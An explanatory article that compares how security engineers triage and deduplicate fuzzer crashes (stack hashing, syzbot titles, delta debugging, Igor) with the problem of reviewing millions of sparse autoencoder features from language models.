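# Sorting and deduplicating the findings of fuzzers and of sparse autoencoders

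## What fuzzers and sparse autoencoders leave for people to review

Fuzzing tests software with a tool, called a fuzzer, that repeatedly runs a program on malformed or unexpected inputs and records the runs that fail. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into pieces, called features, that a person may be able to understand. The two technologies have little in common, but both are automatic searches that produce far more items for review than people can read. A fuzzer can return thousands of crashing inputs that come from a handful of mistakes in the code, and an SAE can return millions of features, nearly all of them unread.

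Security engineers have had this problem for longer, and they handle it with triage, which means deciding which findings a person examines and in what order. A finding here is a single crashing input or a single feature. Much of triage is deduplication, which means grouping findings that have the same underlying cause or content so that a person reads only one from each group. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, now need something similar. How much they can borrow from security engineers depends on how alike the two kinds of findings are.

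### How a fuzzer fills its pile

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2019) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that feeds streams of random characters to other programs. Most modern fuzzers choose inputs less blindly, starting from a few samples called seeds. To test a program that converts GIF images, for example, a fuzzer takes a valid GIF, flips some of its bits, runs the converter on the damaged file and observes the run. If the converter does something new, the fuzzer adds the file to a queue for further mutation; otherwise, it discards the file. It then picks another file from the queue and repeats the process for hours or days.

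"New" mostly means new code coverage. The popular fuzzer AFL tracks which branches of the program each run takes, recording them as pairs of code blocks that ran one after the other. A mutated file that reaches a new branch is worth keeping even if nothing broke, because further mutations of it may reach more of the program. Manès and colleagues class this as grey-box fuzzing. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs, while a white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic, which makes it slower.

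Coverage shows which code a run executed. To decide whether the run failed, a fuzzer also needs a check called an oracle. The simplest oracle is whether the program crashes, but it misses many errors. For example, a program that reads past the end of an array crashes only if it touches memory that the system has not made available to it. Testers therefore often compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report such errors when they happen. Any rule that a tool can check by watching a run can serve as an oracle.

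A bug is the flaw in the code that causes a crash, and one bug can cause a huge number of crashes. If a program copies text into a fixed-length buffer without checking the text's length, any text that is too long will crash it. Mutation also produces groups of similar files, so when one file makes the program run the unchecked copy, the others in its group tend to do so too. AFL also keeps collecting crashes after it finds the first one.

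AFL is meant to keep only crashes that look different. It counts a crash as unique if the run took a branch that no earlier crash took, or skipped a branch that all earlier crashes took. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, give a toy program for which this rule fails. The program checks whether the input begins with the letter "a" and takes one of two branches accordingly. Both branches call the same broken function, so AFL reports two unique crashes for one bug.

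They then measured the extent of this problem on a real program, cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes the names C++ compilers give to functions. Repeated 24-hour runs of AFL and a faster variant, AFLFast, had produced 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs on an old version. They built a version of the program for each later change to its source code, 812 in all, and ran every crashing input on every version to find which change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

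Three of the nine bugs produced about 98% of the inputs, and the most common one produced 31,103. The rarest produced only two, so someone who read a thousand inputs at random would have about a 3.5% chance of seeing it. The number of crashing inputs is also a poor guide to the number of bugs. AFLFast produced far more crashing inputs than AFL, a statistically significant difference (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in bugs found per run was small and not quite significant (p = 0.066).

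### What an SAE hands over

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A single neuron, which produces one of these numbers, usually responds to several unrelated subjects. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large models.

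An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Take one token's activations as a vector $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$ in a large dictionary,

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. This number is the raw activation of the feature on that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features that are active:

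$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that it contributes, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\right].$$

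The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature's activation and pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in exchange for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

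Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. To a reviewer, the output of all three designs looks much the same.

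Reviewers of a sparse autoencoder's features start with an index number for each one but no name. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues show examples from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly, with every token shaded by the strength of the activation, and they link to a larger random sample that includes weaker cases. Feature 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary is easy to interpret because the snippets all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Feature 3 in their smallest dictionary is harder. One snippet concerns a bridge that every train line has to cross, another an underwater tunnel near Oakland, and another an aqueduct in Wales. The researchers read it as transit infrastructure.

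Texts show what activates a feature, but a researcher has to change the feature and watch the output to see what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers Austin, but when they suppressed a group of features related to Dallas, it named the capitals of other states, as one would expect if they had interpreted the features correctly.

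### How long it would take to read everything

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Many of the features never did anything. The researchers called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, and by that test roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the three dictionaries were dead. Nobody needs to read a dead feature, since there are no activating texts to read. (A feature for something that turns up once in fifty million tokens would probably fail the same test, so a few of the dead may only be rare.)

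That leaves about 11.7 million live features in the largest dictionary. In one minute, a reviewer can skim a feature's top texts and guess at a label, but not test the guess. At that rate, reviewing every live feature would take about 196,000 hours, or 98 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

In June 2024, about two weeks after that dictionary appeared, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published one with 16 million features for GPT-4. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of features die in training. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that kept training dead features, which cut the dead share to 7% by the same ten-million-token test. Although this dictionary is smaller than the earlier one, it leaves people more live features to review, about 15 million.

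| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live | Hours at one minute each | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 17,000 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 45,000 | 23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 196,000 | 98 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 248,000 | 124 |

For comparison, the 57,142 cxxfilt crashes at the same unrealistic minute apiece would take about 950 hours, or half a working year.

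All of these dictionaries date from 2024, and no size published since exceeds 34 million features. The largest since then is from March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features spread over all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku for the Dallas experiment. (Strictly, it is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what some of the model's layers compute instead of reconstructing one layer's activations.) Open dictionaries are much smaller. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses public transcoders with up to 2.5 million features, and individual dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have at most about a million. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes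 an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, but doesn't give its feature count. The big labs may well have larger dictionaries that they have not written about.

Even small dictionaries leave many features to review, because they are released in suites. The first Gemma Scope contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Google DeepMind (2025) released its successor in December 2025 for every size of the Gemma 3 model. The standard set for one layer of one model is twelve SAEs, one for each combination of three positions in the layer, two widths and two sparsity levels, with roughly 1.6 million features in total. The work starts over with each new model, because current practice is to train and label a separate dictionary for each. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one dictionary for several models partly for this reason.

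Reviewing only the features active in one conversation, rather than the whole dictionary, doesn't reduce the work much. In a June 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers point out that the number of activations to review is the number of tokens times the number of features active on each. With up to 300 active features per token, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a 500-token reply could have 150,000 activations. To reduce this, they train an SAE on model activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation, so a whole turn has only as many active features to review as a single token.

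An auditor who uses a smaller dictionary might miss a lot. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own feature, and an auditor may well care most about something rare. But more features may not mean proportionally more concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines the possibility that dictionaries scale badly when the model represents something as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. The extra features might then cover the same surface more finely, so a reviewer would read the same idea many times.

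### A crash has passed a test and a feature has not

The findings that fuzzers and sparse autoencoders leave for people to review differ both in number and in the criteria for including them.

For every crash a fuzzer reports, an oracle has detected that the program failed, and the reviewer can run the input again to see the failure. A flaw in the program causes the crash, and a patch can identify that flaw. Klees and colleagues use this to define when crashes share a bug. Two inputs that crash a program show the same bug if one suitably minimal fix stops both crashes.

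What counts as one bug is partly a matter of judgement, as the paper acknowledges. One change to cxxfilt combined several fixes and had to be split by hand into five. Four inputs stopped crashing after changes that had no visible connection with the crash, and the paper leaves those unexplained. The oracle also doesn't measure importance, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. But drawing the line between bugs differently would not change the overall result, because there were 57,142 inputs and only nine fixes.

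A feature is in the dictionary only because it lowered the training loss by helping to rebuild activations with few active features. That is no evidence that the model is doing something wrong when the feature is active, or that the feature matters to anything the model does. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and warned readers not to make too much of their existence. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel. Anthropic has compared auditing a new model to being given a million lines of code and told to find the flaws. An engineer using a fuzzer at least gets the inputs that make the code fail.

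The comparison is weaker for the bug behind the crash, because researchers do not agree on what stands behind a feature. Candidates include a concept in the text and a direction that the model itself uses, which the SAE has found or failed to find. Barez and colleagues describe the difficulty with the second idea. Even if the model builds its activations from a fixed set of true directions, training an SAE will reliably recover them only if they overlap very little. If they overlap a lot, several different sparse combinations add up to the same activations, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in a large language model. The symptoms appear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point and often get back fewer than half of its features.

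This is why many papers call the entries "latents" and save "feature" for whatever the model really uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats dictionary entries as candidate estimates. It also warns that a low share of dead entries, such as the 7% figure for GPT-4, shows that the dictionary is in use but not that its entries are the model's own features.

None of this makes features arbitrary. Many features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same idea in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it although the SAE was trained only on text. Both would be unlikely by chance. Suppressing or strengthening features also often changes the output in the way their labels predict. Still, Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations, and Lindsey and colleagues wrote a year later that their notion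 of a feature "remains fuzzy".

Ablation, which means setting a feature to zero or to its average value to see what changes, is an imperfect substitute for the patch. A concept can survive the removal of its feature because other features carry it too. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether switching on the feature alone produces the matching behaviour, and whether the effect is confined to that concept. These checks are useful for one feature but much harder to apply to 11.7 million. Their results are also a matter of degree, whereas an input either crashes the patched program or doesn't.

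### Screening, grouping and ranking

Triage means screening out findings that no person needs to see, grouping findings with the same cause or content, and ranking the groups to determine which one a person opens first.

A fuzzer's oracle does most of the screening before a person reviews the findings, and the lack of an equivalent is the greatest disadvantage for interpretability researchers. They can easily remove dead features, but to screen further they need a specific question. *Planning or Improvisation?* investigated whether language models choose a rhyme before they write the line. From a dictionary of 426,000 features on the model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept only those whose decoder directions pointed to clean English words, then grouped them by rhyme. They were left with 287, which a person can read in an afternoon. Researchers can also narrow the search by choosing prompts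 that bring out a particular behaviour. But an auditor who wants to know whether anything is wrong with a model has no such filter.

Grouping can go wrong in two ways. Overcounting splits one bug or concept into several groups, as when AFL reports tens of thousands of unique crashes for nine bugs. With features, this happens when one concept is spread over several entries, for instance because a larger dictionary has split a broad feature into narrower ones. Conflation puts different bugs or concepts into one group. Fuzzing tools that compare only the last few function calls before a crash risk this whenever two bugs fail in the same place. For features, Barez and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one feature for investment banks and another for river banks. A tool that groups features by the word they fire on would merge the two.

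Stricter rules for what counts as the same finding increase overcounting, where one finding is split across several groups, and reduce conflation, where different findings are merged. Conflation is worse because it can hide a finding altogether. Overcounting wastes the reviewer's time, but the reviewer can see the same finding recurring. If the two inputs from the rarest cxxfilt bug are grouped with the 31,103 from the most common one, whoever opens that group will almost certainly read about the common bug, fix it and miss the rare one.

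After fixing a bug, an engineer can rerun every input in the group, and any that trigger a different bug will still crash the program. A researcher who interprets a group of features by reading only one has no similar test to reveal the features that don't belong.

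## Grouping crashes by stack trace

Most tools that group crashes compare their stack traces. A stack trace lists the function calls that were in progress when the program crashed, and each entry in it is a frame. The function that failed is at the top, its caller is below it, and so on down to the function that started the program. Two crashes with the same top frames probably come from the same bug, so a tool can turn those frames into a short code, or stack hash. It puts crashes with the same hash in one group, or bucket, and treats them as one bug.

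### From crashing input to bucket

The tool first reruns the input, because engineers can do little with a crash that doesn't recur. Google's *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz, the company's fuzzing service, calls a crash reliably reproducible only if the same input consistently produces the same crash signature.

The rerun should use a build with a sanitizer. A program that has corrupted its own memory can keep running and later crash in a function unrelated to the bug. A sanitizer usually stops the program much closer to the faulty operation and prints the stack trace from there.

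The tool then normalises the frames by removing differences that are irrelevant to the bug. A raw trace is a list of memory addresses, which change between runs because operating systems load programs at random locations. *Casr-Cluster* (2021), a tool for Linux programs, therefore identifies each frame by its module and the offset within that module. If the build contains debugging information, a tool can use function names and line numbers instead. The tool should also discard frames that appear in every crash, such as the one for the function that prints the trace.

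Next, the tool computes a hash from the top N frames, where N is usually between three and five. Crashes with the same hash go in the same bucket, so a difference in any one of these frames separates them. If no bucket has the new crash's hash, the tool creates one, and a person has another crash to read. *Casr-Cluster* makes this comparison less strict by giving more weight to the frames near the top.

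Molnar, Li and Wagner (2009) introduced an older method, the fuzzy stack hash, in *Dynamic Test Generation to Find Integer Bugs in x86 Binary Linux Programs*. According to *Paper notes* by the security researcher argp, the hash includes the function's name, the name of the compiled file that contains it, and the line number without its last digit for each of the top N frames. Lines 120 to 129 are therefore equivalent, so a small edit higher up in the file often leaves the hash unchanged.

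Whether a stack hash includes call addresses or only function names can change the count of unique crashes tenfold. *How Fuzzers Decide if a Crash is Unique*, a comparison of two fuzzers on the security blog Insinuator, uses a test program with one bug and ten places that call the buggy function, one for each digit that the input can start with. The fuzzer honggfuzz, which uses stack hashes, recorded 707 crashes and counted ten as unique. All ten traces contained the same functions, but the call came from a different address in `main` each time. A hash of the function names alone would have put them in one bucket.

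AFL++, a successor to AFL, also counted ten unique crashes, because it follows AFL's branch-based rule and each digit leads down a different branch. In a second test program, the crash came at the end of `main` whatever the digit. There honggfuzz counted one unique crash out of 2,454, while AFL++ still counted ten. AFL also comes with a stricter tool, afl-cmin, which keeps only inputs that reach a branch no other input reaches. Klees and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that had applied it to a fuzzer's final output.

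### Choosing the number of frames

Klees and colleagues show the effect of N with a small program. The function `format` has a bug that corrupts a string. `format` passes the string to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, call `format`, so there are two routes to the same bug. Now suppose the program also contains a second faulty function, `trim`, which corrupts the string in a different way before calling `prepare`.

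| N | Crash through `f` | Crash through `g` | Crash through `trim` | Buckets for the two bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | output, prepare | output, prepare | output, prepare | 1 |
| 3 | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, trim | 2 |
| 5 | output, prepare, format, f, … | output, prepare, format, g, … | output, prepare, trim, … | 3 |

With N = 3, each bug gets exactly one bucket. With N = 5, the hash includes `f` and `g`, so the tool splits the `format` bug across two buckets. With N = 2, the hash includes neither faulty function, so the tool puts both bugs in the same bucket.

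Raising N, the number of top stack frames compared, can split buckets but never merge them, because two crashes with the same top five frames also have the same top three. The best N for a bug depends on how many calls lie between the faulty function and the crash. That number varies between bugs in the same program, so any single N is a compromise.

If the faulty function has returned before the crash, it is no longer on the stack, so no value of N helps. In Insinuator's second program, `vuln` frees a block of memory and `main` later frees it again, which causes the crash. The trace lists `main` and some C library functions but not `vuln`, and it would look the same if a different function had freed the block first. AddressSanitizer prints a separate trace for the first free, which includes `vuln`, but a hash of the crash trace leaves it out.

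Without a sanitizer, the top three frames of that crash are `raise`, `abort` and `__libc_message`, functions the C library calls to shut a program down. With N = 3, every memory error that the library catches this way would get the same hash, whatever its cause, unless the tool removed those frames first.

### Stack hashes tested on nine known bugs

The cxxfilt experiment measured how often both kinds of error happen. To match inputs to bugs reliably, Klees and colleagues compiled all 812 versions of the program with sanitizers and counted a sanitizer report as a crash. Without sanitizers, a change that only rearranged the program's memory could have hidden a crash, and they would have mistaken the change for a fix. They then hashed the top three stack frames of each crash and compared the hashes with the bugs.

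| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Found only with this bug | Shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 | 19 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 119 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

AFL counted 57,044 unique crashes, not including the 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version. Klees and colleagues put this at a 6,339-fold overcount. Stack hashing reduced the crashes to 595 hashes, a 66-fold overcount, though this total counts a hash once for each bug that shares it. An engineer who spent one minute on each crash could read one per hash in about ten hours, instead of taking 950 hours to read them all.

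These totals exaggerate the advantage of stack hashing. AFL applied its rule to each run separately, so it counted similar crashes again in every run, while each stack hash was counted only once across all runs. Within one run, a bug with 500 crashes that AFL classified as unique would have had about 46 stack hashes on average.

The overcounting varies widely between bugs. Bug B alone has 362 hashes, and bugs B and D together account for 521 of the hashes, while all 568 inputs for bug H have the same hash.

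On average, about 16% of the hashes for a bug's crashes also appeared in crashes from another bug. The overlap was worse for some bugs. Bug F had 232 inputs but only one hash that no other bug shared, so an engineer who read one crash per bucket could easily have missed it. Bug G had two inputs and shared every hash with other bugs, so a tool that kept only the first crash in each bucket would have lost it unless one of those inputs arrived first. Klees and colleagues found five cases in which only one crash revealed a bug and that crash shared its hash with crashes from another bug.

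Better grouping would not have recovered bugs that the fuzzer never triggered, and no single run triggered all nine. Every run triggered bugs B, D and E, but none triggered more than five of the other six.

These error rates may not hold for other programs, since cxxfilt is only one small program. Klees and colleagues cite a study by van Tonder and colleagues that also found overcounting by both methods on other programs. However, the crashes in that study came from altering one known crashing input rather than from ordinary fuzzing.

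### How ClusterFuzz and syzbot group crashes

ClusterFuzz groups crashes by crash state, Google's term for a signature generated from the stack trace. A sample bug report from Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome, lists a crash state of three frames alongside the type of crash, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Google's glossary still uses this definition but does not specify the number of frames.

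*Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue* (alexcrichton, 2022) reports that ClusterFuzz merged two different bugs in Wasmtime, a program written in Rust that runs WebAssembly code. A ClusterFuzz maintainer replied in September 2022, confirming that the service was using the top three entries of the stack trace. When a check in a Rust program fails, about ten error-handling functions run before the program stops, and they fill the top of the trace. ClusterFuzz was already skipping most of these functions, but it included the error message in the signature, and the two bugs had the same message because each made an equality check fail.

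The maintainers were reluctant to change the rule because a stricter one would split other bugs into more duplicate reports for developers. The solution, alexcrichton reported in the same discussion, was to change Rust's fuzzing library instead, so that each test program adds its own frame to the trace. A maintainer pointed out that if several test programs in one project trigger the same bug, ClusterFuzz may now report it several times.

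Syzbot, Google's service for fuzzing the Linux kernel, uses a simpler rule. It gives each crash a title containing the crash type and the function where it happened, and groups crashes with the same title. One title is "KASAN: use-after-free Read in map_lookup_elem". KASAN is the kernel's address sanitizer, and a use-after-free is an attempt to use memory the program has released. The rule amounts to a stack hash with N = 1 plus the crash type.

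### Kernel bugs with several titles

By November 2020, syzbot had produced more than 10 million crash reports in about three years. Mu, Wu and colleagues, in *An In-depth Analysis of Duplicated Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2022), examined the 3.24 million of these reports that concerned bugs developers had already fixed. Syzbot had grouped them under 2,526 titles. The researchers treated titles closed by the same patch as one bug and counted 1,686 bugs, or about 1.5 titles per bug. Most bugs had one title, but 351 had several, and one had 45.

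An overcount of 1.5 is much smaller than the 66 for cxxfilt. A rule that uses only one frame should split fewer bugs, although the programs are too different to compare directly. It should also merge more bugs, which Mu and colleagues did not measure. They considered merging harmless because syzbot keeps fuzzing the kernel after a fix, and a new crash under the old title shows that a bug remains. This works only if the fuzzer triggers the remaining bug again, which could take a long time for a bug as rare as cxxfilt's bug G.

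Besides adding reading time, duplicate titles can divide work on the same bug among different people. For about one in six of the bugs with several titles, completely different people were handling each title. In one case, this split also led to a wrong fix. The kernel had released a block of memory that a function was still using, and a smaller object had taken its place. Syzbot first reported the bug as a read past the end of a block of memory, so developers limited how much data the function could copy. A second title correctly described the bug as a use-after-free, but the developers connected the two titles only after they had installed the wrong fix.

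Five kernel experts spent about 2,400 hours investigating why the titles differed in a sample of 120 bugs, and reproduced 109 of the bugs. For half of these, different inputs had reached the faulty code by different routes, so the kernel failed in different functions. Other causes were unrelated to the input. For example, compilers sometimes copy a small function into its caller, a step called inlining, so the title of a crash in the same place can contain the small function's name in one build and the caller's in another.

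Mu and colleagues then built a tool that takes two reports and tries to remove each possible cause of the difference between them. For example, if one report came from KASAN and the other from another sanitizer, the tool reruns the first crash under the second sanitizer. If the result matches the second report, both reports come from the same bug.

| Cause of the extra titles | Bugs affected, of 109 | What the tool does | Duplicate pairs found |
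|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | 55 | Compares the test programs | 256 of 341 |
| Order in which threads ran | 18 | Adds short random delays and reruns | 62 of 122 |
| Memory layout | 18 | Delays the reuse of released memory and reruns | 178 of 178 |
| Kernel version | 14 | Swaps the test programs between kernels | 43 of 43, with inlining |
| Different sanitizers | 13 | Reruns under matching sanitizer settings | 33 of 33 |
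| Inlining | 8 | Compares traces with inlined functions restored | Counted with kernel version |

Only the comparison of test programs relies on resemblance. Each test program is a list of system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The tool measures the similarity of two lists $S$ and $S'$ as

$$\text{similarity}(S, S') = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(S, S')}{\max(|S|, |S'|)},$$

where $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the smallest total cost of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. Replacing a call with one of the same kind costs only the fraction of its arguments that differ. To choose a threshold, the researchers measured pairs of reports that they knew to be about different bugs. The average similarity was 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and they set the threshold 3.5 standard deviations higher, at 0.65. Setting a threshold this way requires no patches, only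 pairs known to be different, so researchers could do the same when comparing SAE features.

They tested the tool on 400 reports of 177 bugs, which make 79,800 possible pairs. It found 572 of the 717 duplicate pairs, about 80%, and wrongly joined ten pairs, all when comparing test programs. They also reimplemented ClusterFuzz's method, which compares the function names in two traces one by one and treats the crashes as duplicates if the average similarity exceeds 0.8. It found 364 duplicate pairs, about 51%, and wrongly joined 829.

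About 70% of the crash pairs that the ClusterFuzz method joined came from different bugs, even though its false positive rate was about 1%. Almost all pairs in a large collection come from different bugs, so even 1% of them can outnumber the real duplicates. The same problem would affect any attempt to compare millions of sparse autoencoder features pair by pair.

The new tool had an advantage in this test, because Mu and colleagues had designed it after studying the same duplicates. They also tried it on bugs that were still open in January 2021, where it identified 27 groups of duplicates. They checked 20 of these groups by hand and found no mistakes. They also checked 20 groups that the tool had classified as non-duplicates and found one that it had missed. The method is slow. Testing about 80,000 pairs took two servers around two weeks, partly because each new sanitizer setting requires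 recompiling the kernel.

Syzbot's rule has improved since the period the study covers. In February 2021, its developers announced in *syzbot reporting less duplicates* (2021) that it would merge all bad memory accesses in the same function, whatever the crash type. It also began to merge some kinds of hangs. The two titles behind the wrong fix named the same function, so the new rule would merge them. It would not help when one bug crashes the kernel in different functions.

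People still correct the remaining grouping errors. According to Google's syzbot instructions from May 2024, a developer can email one command to mark a report as a duplicate and another to separate it again. Titles also affect which bugs developers look at first. According to Google's *Bugs scoring* from December 2025, syzbot orders its queue by the class of bug in the title, placing writes to freed memory ahead of reads from it.

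### Signs that N is wrong

Few engineers can check their buckets against 812 versions of a program, but they can notice a badly chosen N during ordinary work.

If N is too large, one patch will often stop the crashes in several buckets, and developers will keep marking new reports as duplicates. Many buckets will have the same top frames and differ only further down, as with `f` and `g`. The number of buckets will keep growing as the fuzzer runs, even though developers are fixing few distinct bugs.

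If N is too small, some inputs in a bucket will still crash the program after a correct fix. ClusterFuzz reruns its test cases once a day, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*, so it can detect these crashes if it has kept the inputs. Syzbot grouped leaks in several device drivers under one title, for memory leaks in the function `hub_event`, and crashes under that title continued after developers fixed one of the leaks. A hash made entirely of library or error-handling frames, as in the Wasmtime case, is another sign that N is too small. Different crash types in one bucket are weaker evidence, because the kernel study found that a single bug can cause several types.

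An engineer who has kept the full traces can also recompute the hashes for several values of N without rerunning the program. If a larger N splits a bucket, reading one crash from each part will usually show whether the crashes come from different bugs or from the same bug reached through different call paths.

Sometimes signs of both errors appear together. With N = 3, cxxfilt's bug B had 362 hashes, while bug G shared all of its hashes with other bugs. A larger N might have separated bug G, but it could not have reduced the number of hashes for bug B. A smaller N might have reduced that number, but it would have left bug G merged with other bugs. In such cases, the engineer needs evidence from outside the top of the stack.

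## Grouping crashes by root cause

To group crashes by bug more closely than a stack hash does, a tool can compare whole runs of the program, or look for a code change that stops the crash or the one that first made it possible. It can also compare stack traces by similarity instead of requiring their hashes to match. All of these methods take more work than hashing three frames.

### Shrinking the input and the run

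A crashing input usually contains a lot of material unrelated to the bug. Test-case reduction tools remove it by deleting part of the input, rerunning the program and keeping the deletion if the program still crashes. Engineers do this mainly to make debugging easier, but it also helps with grouping, because two inputs that trigger the same bug look more alike without the irrelevant parts.

The best-known method for shrinking an input that causes a crash is delta debugging. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and Sun, 2025) describes the usual version, ddmin. It splits the input in two and tests whether either part alone crashes the program. If one does, ddmin discards the rest and starts again. If neither does, it tries deleting each part in turn. If the program no longer crashes after any of these deletions, ddmin cuts the parts in half and repeats.

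Suppose an eight-byte file crashes a program only if it contains both byte 3 and byte 6. Neither half of the file causes the crash alone, so ddmin tries quarters. No quarter causes it alone either, but the program still crashes after ddmin removes bytes 1 and 2, and then bytes 7 and 8. Working with single bytes, ddmin then removes bytes 4 and 5, leaving only bytes 3 and 6.

Reducing one randomly generated C program can take hours. The reduced program can also trigger a different bug from the original, because the tool usually checks only that the program still fails. This problem is known as bug slippage.

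AFL's reduction tool, afl-tmin, shortens files, but a short file can still cause a long run. A few bytes that set an image's width and height can make a program loop over millions of pixels. Deleting bytes can even lengthen the run, for instance if it damages the file's structure and the program runs extra code to recover. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Igor*. For one bug in the certificate tool x509, afl-tmin shortened the inputs by 41% on average but removed only about 5% of the branches the program took. For one bug in pdftoppm, which converts PDF pages to images, it shortened the inputs by 82%, yet about 15% of them made the program take more branches than before.

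### How Igor compares whole runs

Igor, Jiang and colleagues' tool, therefore shortens the run as well as the input. Two bugs rarely share an entire stack trace, so Igor first hashes whole traces and keeps at most the 50 most varied crashes for each hash. In their test, this left 5,531 of about 254,000 crashes. Igor then shortens each remaining input with afl-tmin.

The next step uses a fuzzer called IgorFuzz, which looks for simpler runs instead of new code. It keeps any mutated input that still crashes the program and produces a simpler run. A run counts as simpler if it skips a branch that the old run took, even if it adds others, or if it takes some branches fewer times and none more often.

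IgorFuzz allows new branches because, if it required fewer branches at every step, it could get stuck on a run that no single mutation shortens, even though a much shorter one exists. When time runs out (the recommended limit is 15 minutes per crash), it chooses the input that takes the fewest branches while still crashing at the same place as the original. Two bugs can share a crash location, so the chosen input could trigger a different bug, but when Jiang and colleagues tested the final inputs against patches, none did.

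Igor then records the basic blocks, or stretches of code with no branches inside them, that each reduced run passes through. It builds a control-flow graph from them, with a node for each block and an edge between any two blocks that ran one after the other. It leaves out library code and anything the sanitizer did after detecting the error. A loop gives the same graph whether it runs ten times or a thousand, which removes a large source of irrelevant differences.

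To compare two graphs, Igor uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel. Each node starts with a label, in this case the address of its block. In every round, each node gets a new label that combines its old label with those of its neighbours. If $c_h(G,\ell)$ is the number of nodes in graph $G$ with label $\ell$ after $h$ rounds, the similarity of two graphs is

$$k(G,G') = \sum_{h=0}^{H}\sum_{\ell} c_h(G,\ell)\,c_h(G',\ell).$$

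Dividing by $\sqrt{k(G,G)\,k(G',G')}$ puts the result between 0 and 1. Each block appears only once in a graph, so before any relabelling the sum counts the blocks that both runs used. After one round, it counts the shared blocks that also have the same neighbours, and further rounds compare larger neighbourhoods. Two runs that use the same code but reach it by different routes therefore score lower than two that follow the same route.

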